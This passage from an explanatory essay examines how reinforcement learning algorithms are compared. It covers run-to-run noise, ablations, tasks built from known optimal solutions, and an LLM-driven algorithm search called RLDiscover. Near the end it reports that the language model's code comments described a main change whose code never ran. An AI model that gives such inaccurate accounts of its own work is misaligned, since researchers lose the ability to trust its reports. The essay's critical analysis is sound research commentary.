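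Khatri and colleagues measured the variation between runs only for ScaleRL. They trained it three times, found that the ceiling varied by at most ±0.015, and used a margin of 0.02 to compare other methods. That margin assumes that the other methods are about as consistent as ScaleRL, which the team chose partly for its stability. The GRPO recipe they tested became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, and several GSPO runs suddenly got much worse partway through. A curve fitted before such a collapse would predict steady improvement.

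The prediction also depends on the shape of the curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for the earlier stages of language-model training, to the first half of the largest run. It predicted a ceiling of 1.0, or every problem solved. Their own curve predicted 0.645, close to where the run levelled off. That is good evidence for their formula in this case, but a fitted curve applies only while the starting model and training data stay the same. A larger model trained with the same recipe had a ceiling of 0.71, which a curve fitted to the smaller model could not have predicted.

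Testing the assumption about noise would take fairly little compute. Three runs of 4,000 GPU-hours use less than one of 16,000, so researchers could repeat each method at the smaller budget before relying on a single long run. If GRPO's short runs varied much more than ScaleRL's, a margin of 0.02 would be too narrow for comparing them.

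## Ranking algorithms and explaining why one does better

If a comparison satisfies all five premises and A scores higher than B, someone choosing between them for similar tasks can choose A. But A may differ from B in how it estimates returns, explores and updates its network, and the ranking doesn't show which of these differences produced the gain or what conditions the gain depends on. Researchers need this information to decide which part of A to copy when improving B, and users with unusual problems need it to judge whether A's advantage will carry over.

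### The cost of a reliable ranking

*Position* argues that benchmark scores shouldn't be the only evidence for a new algorithm, because a rigorous benchmark often takes too much compute to run and researchers are unlikely to solve this problem. It also argues that even if compute were not a constraint, a perfect ranking would show only that an algorithm worked, not why.

To support the first premise, the researchers ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small tasks, or 37 million runs in all, and treated the results as the truth. They then drew 1,000 smaller datasets at each of six sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm and task, and checked whether the usual bootstrap intervals were right.

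With equal weights for all tasks, the intervals failed too often unless each combination had at least 50 or 100 runs (the paper gives both figures). At 100 runs, the average interval was still 0.15 wide on a scale where overall scores mostly fall between 0 and 1. The 2020 study by Jordan and colleagues chose weights so that no algorithm could win through the weighting alone. With weights like these, finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more per combination, unless one algorithm dominated on every task.

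At 100 runs per combination, this comparison needs 8 × 14 × 100 = 11,200 runs. If each run takes five minutes, 1,000 processors can finish them in about an hour. A run on Atari 100k takes four hours on a graphics card, so 11,200 runs of that length would take 44,800 GPU-hours, or about five years on one card.

These figures are for ranking all eight algorithms, which is hard because some are nearly equal. Separating two algorithms that differ by a full standard deviation takes only 10 to 20 runs each. Several of the eight also drew their learning rate at random for each run, which probably added noise that fixed settings would avoid. The first premise is therefore much stronger for broad rankings than for a single comparison with a large effect.

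The second premise is a forecast. Influential papers have often used one, three or five seeds, so moving to 100 would require at least 20 times as much computation, and tasks are becoming more complex. Large groups do sometimes commit heavy computation to a shared benchmark, as with JumpStart's nearly one million GPU-hours, and fast simulators make some tasks much less demanding to run. But few teams could repeat an effort of JumpStart's size for every new algorithm.

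*Position* concludes that benchmarks should be kept as a check that an idea still works outside a controlled experiment, but that researchers should make weaker claims from them. It also reports a survey of reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. Of 144 papers that were not mainly theoretical, 131 (91%) compared scores, 73 (51%) tested the effect of individual components or settings, and 51 (35%) included an experiment designed to find out how an algorithm works. At least 38 papers (131 + 51 − 144) therefore both compared scores and included an experiment on how an algorithm works.

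### Testing a prediction about exploration

An example in *Position* uses a grid of four rooms with two goals. One is 10 steps from the start and gives a reward of 5, and the other is 17 steps away and gives 10. The agent needs to explore enough to find the better goal. One method adds a bonus to the reward:

bonus = β / √n

Here n is how often the agent has taken that action in that position, and β sets the size of the bonus. Another method starts episodes in places the agent has rarely visited.

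A benchmark would compare methods by how much reward they earn, but the ranking could depend on β. The agent tended to settle for the nearby goal when β was small, and at β = 5 it practically ignored both goals until the bonus had faded.

The researchers instead predicted that restarts would make the agent spend more time in the far room. They compared the bonus alone with the bonus plus restarts, using 100 runs for each. The prediction held for both values of β and for every level of randomness they tried in the agent's movements. This gives a reason to use restarts when good rewards are far from the start, at least in a simulator that can place the agent anywhere. It doesn't show that restarts would help on Atari, where the agent also has to learn from images.

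### What a benchmark can find that a planned test may miss

A researcher who designs a controlled experiment usually chooses both the prediction and the task. A shared benchmark tests every algorithm on the same tasks, which other people chose. It's also more useful than a controlled experiment to someone who needs a working controller and doesn't mind why it works. Even JumpStart's imperfect ranking gave such users a better shortlist than picking at random.

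Benchmarks can also reveal failures that nobody predicted, such as MBPO's on the DeepMind tasks. A test of MBPO's learned model on a Gym task could have confirmed the theory behind it without revealing this failure. Once a benchmark reveals such a failure, researchers can run controlled experiments to look for the cause.

### Changing one component

An ablation removes or replaces one component of an algorithm and leaves the rest unchanged. Kostrikov and colleagues did this when they ran DrQ without its image shifts. If the score falls, the component mattered in that setting, but its contribution may depend on the other components. Suppose a new algorithm adds components X and Y to an old one:

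| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 60 |
| With X only | 70 |
| With Y only | 70 |
| With both | 100 |

Suppose a new algorithm adds components X and Y to an old one and scores 40 points higher. Removing either component from the new algorithm lowers its score by 30 points, but adding X alone to the old algorithm raises its score by only 10, because X helps more when Y is present. A paper that reported only removals would seem to show a total benefit of 60 points, when the actual improvement is 40. Components can also have overlapping effects, as in ScaleRL.

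Testing every combination of five components requires 2⁵ = 32 versions of the algorithm, each run across seeds and tasks. If researchers tuned the learning rate for the full version, versions with components removed use a learning rate that wasn't chosen for them.

*Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that changed only PPO's optimizer. Researchers generated 160 unstable control tasks and trained PPO with Adam on half of them and with RAdam, a variant of Adam, on the other half. They divided each agent's cost by the lowest possible cost for its task. The variance of these ratios was 2.59 times as large with one optimizer as with the other (p ≈ 0.00002).

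This test compared the two optimizers on the variance of PPO's performance across tasks, not on its average. The p-value may be too low, because the test is sensitive to scores that aren't normally distributed, and cost ratios often have a long tail. Training both versions of PPO on the same tasks would also have made the comparison more direct.

### Building a task from its solution

The researchers knew the lowest possible cost because they built the tasks using converse optimality. In this method, the designer first chooses the lowest achievable cost and then works out a task that has it, rather than defining a task and then looking for the best policy, as is usual.

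Here is a one-dimensional example. An agent at position s should stay near 0, and its action a pushes it left or right. Each step costs 1.8s² + a², and the discount factor is 0.8. The designer wants the lowest total cost from any position to be 5s², and needs to find how the agent must move. If its next position is fs + a, the number f has to satisfy:

5s² = minimum over a of [1.8s² + a² + 0.8 × 5(fs + a)²]

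The best action is a = −0.8fs. Substituting it gives 5s² = 1.8s² + 0.8f²s², which f = 2 satisfies. The best action is therefore −1.6s, which reduces the agent's distance from 0 to 0.4 of its previous value at every step, whereas the distance doubles if the agent takes no action.

The designer can now measure a trained agent against the best possible one. An agent that learned a = −1.4s would have a total cost of about 5.28s², 6% above the minimum, while one that learned a = −1.2s would have a cost of 6.64s², 33% above it. An ordinary benchmark would rank these agents correctly, but it wouldn't show that the first was already close to optimal.

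Ibrahim and colleagues extended this method to tasks with random disturbances. In several dimensions, many motions have the same lowest cost, so the designer can add interactions between the joints of a robot arm without changing the solution. A program checks the equation at many points and confirms that the system stays stable under the best policy.

The experiments tested five algorithms on simulated arms, starting from either varied positions or a single position, and on a vehicle that responds to commands with a delay. The table shows the average excess cost as a multiple of the lowest possible cost, so 0 would be perfect.

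| Algorithm | Arm, varied starts | Arm, one start | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 59 | 1,530 | 12,200 |
| SAC | 165 | 1,510 | 7,760 |
| PPO | 332 | 65 | 16 |
| DDPG | 2,290 | 648 | 14,600 |
| A2C | 2,360 | 1,110 | 5,600 |

TD3 had the lowest average cost on the arm with varied starts, but that was still about 60 times the minimum. A ranking alone would not have shown how badly all five algorithms did. PPO clearly led with a single start, but TD3's lead over PPO with varied starts is less certain because their 95% intervals overlap. The intervals come from resampling test trajectories, so they may understate the variation between training runs.

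Dividing by the lowest cost can exaggerate small errors when that cost is close to zero. For the vehicle, a second measure adds up the extra cost without dividing it. PPO did quite well by this measure, with a total of about 3, while the other algorithms' totals ranged from 594 to 3,220.

The comparison is still unfair despite the known optimum, because PPO and A2C received substantially more experience on the vehicle than the other three algorithms. The extra experience can't fully explain PPO's lead, since A2C had it too and did far worse, but a fair test would give every algorithm the same amount. Knowing the optimum also doesn't show why one algorithm does better. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that varied starts help TD3 and SAC by filling their replay buffers with more diverse experience. Testing this would require changing what the buffers contain.

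Ouerdane and colleagues add tasks in which the best action changes abruptly when the agent crosses a line. After 30,000 steps of training, the average excess cost was 1.05 times the minimum for SAC, 1.18 for DDPG, 5.04 for TD3, 5.14 for PPO and 12.97 for A2C. DDPG came second here but last on the vehicle. The short training probably favoured the algorithms that reuse stored experience. One of the five versions of the task does not meet the paper's condition for a known optimum, and the text and the results table are inconsistent about whether the averages include it.

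Ouerdane and colleagues also show how to separate poor learning from missing information. Suppose the lowest possible cost is 100 for an agent that sees everything and 130 for one with a noisy sensor. If an agent with that sensor has a cost of 143, only 13 of the 43 points above 100 come from imperfect learning. No algorithm could remove the other 30 without a better sensor.

Researchers can't build Atari games this way, because the method requires equations they can solve. Most of the tasks have quadratic costs. The random disturbances are independent from one step to the next, while those on real robots may persist or grow with speed. Ouerdane and colleagues also warn that researchers could overfit algorithms to the generated tasks if the tasks were used as a narrow leaderboard.

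### Letting benchmark scores choose the algorithm

Automated search for new algorithms relies heavily on benchmark scores. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite parts of SAC, PPO and DQN, and kept the versions that scored best. It divided each program into five parts: the processing of observations, the targets for the value estimates, the value network's loss, the policy's loss and the exploration bonus. The search first changes one part at a time, concentrating on parts where earlier changes helped, and then allows changes to several at once.

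Each search starts with 240 proposals for one task and discards duplicates. The rest pass through three stages, with these typical numbers for SAC on simulated walking and running tasks:

| Stage | Programs tested | Steps per run | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screening | 230 | 50,000 | 1 |
| Second screening | about 18 | 200,000 | 2 |
| Final test | 5 | 1 million | 3 |

This takes about 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 for giving every program the final test. However, the first screening may discard programs that learn slowly early on but do well later.

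The selected programs had higher average scores than the starting versions on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gains were 39.8% for SAC, 83.6% for PPO and 32.1% for DQN. Such consistent improvement would be very unlikely if the changes did nothing, but the size of the gains depended greatly on the starting program.

On HalfCheetah, the search raised the score of the researchers' own SAC from 5,094 to 9,054. CleanRL's SAC scored 11,002 without any search, and a search that started from it reached 11,065. The average score rose on all nine tasks where Li and colleagues started from established implementations, but the median gain was only 2.6%, and six of the nine gains were smaller than the combined variation between seeds.

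They also tested four of the SAC programs, each on eight tasks that its search had not used. Three outperformed the researchers' own SAC on six or seven of the eight. The fourth, developed on the Walker2d robot, did better on only two and much worse on average, partly because it relied on fixed step counts. A later search replaced that program, but they did not run this test on the new version.

These results show that some of the changes carry over to related tasks, but not that the programs beat good existing ones. On HalfCheetah, the best of the four scored about 7,400, still far below CleanRL's score.

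#### How a search can exploit a flawed comparison

A search keeps any change that raises the score, including changes that only make up for a poor baseline. Nearly all the winning programs replaced the value network's squared-error loss with one that limits the effect of large errors. Li and colleagues treat this agreement across separate searches as evidence of a real improvement. But the original DQN already used a similar loss, so for DQN the search partly restored something the baseline had left out. The searches also used a language model whose training data may well have included the technique, which makes their agreement less surprising.

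Picking the highest-scoring program in a search also tends to overestimate how good it is, because its score may partly reflect luck. If the five finalists were equally good and each had three runs, the highest average would typically exceed the true mean by about 0.67 standard deviations of a single run. Li and colleagues retrained the winning PPO and DQN programs and reported the new scores, which were lower than the selection scores on seven of nine tasks. Reporting the new scores removes most of the upward bias, though the retraining apparently used the same three seed numbers as the selection.

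Some large gains came from very few successful runs. On a task where a robot arm picks up an object and places it, the average score rose from 6.8 to 964.7. The new program's three runs scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, so it learned the task in only one of them.

A faulty score can mislead the search directly. On Mountain Car, the starting DQN failed in all ten runs with the worst possible return of −200, but the normalisation converted this to 0.908 out of 1. The selected program reached the goal in eight of ten runs, but its normalised score was 0.937, so the improvement looks tiny.

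The search can also put knowledge of the task into the algorithm. For the robot-arm tasks, the winning programs calculated useful quantities such as distances and added rewards for making progress. A program written for one task isn't a better general-purpose version of SAC, though writing it may be sensible engineering. In 2020, Jordan and colleagues raised the same objection to tuning.

The language model's explanations aren't reliable evidence of what caused a gain. Three of the four DQN programs had comments describing a new way of combining value estimates as the main change, but that code never ran. The PPO program selected for Hopper penalised random actions where the original rewarded them, yet it scored 3,526 to the original's 1,920. All five parts of that program had changed, so we can't tell from its score whether the reversed sign helped or the program did well despite it. Restoring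 the sign and training the program again would test this.
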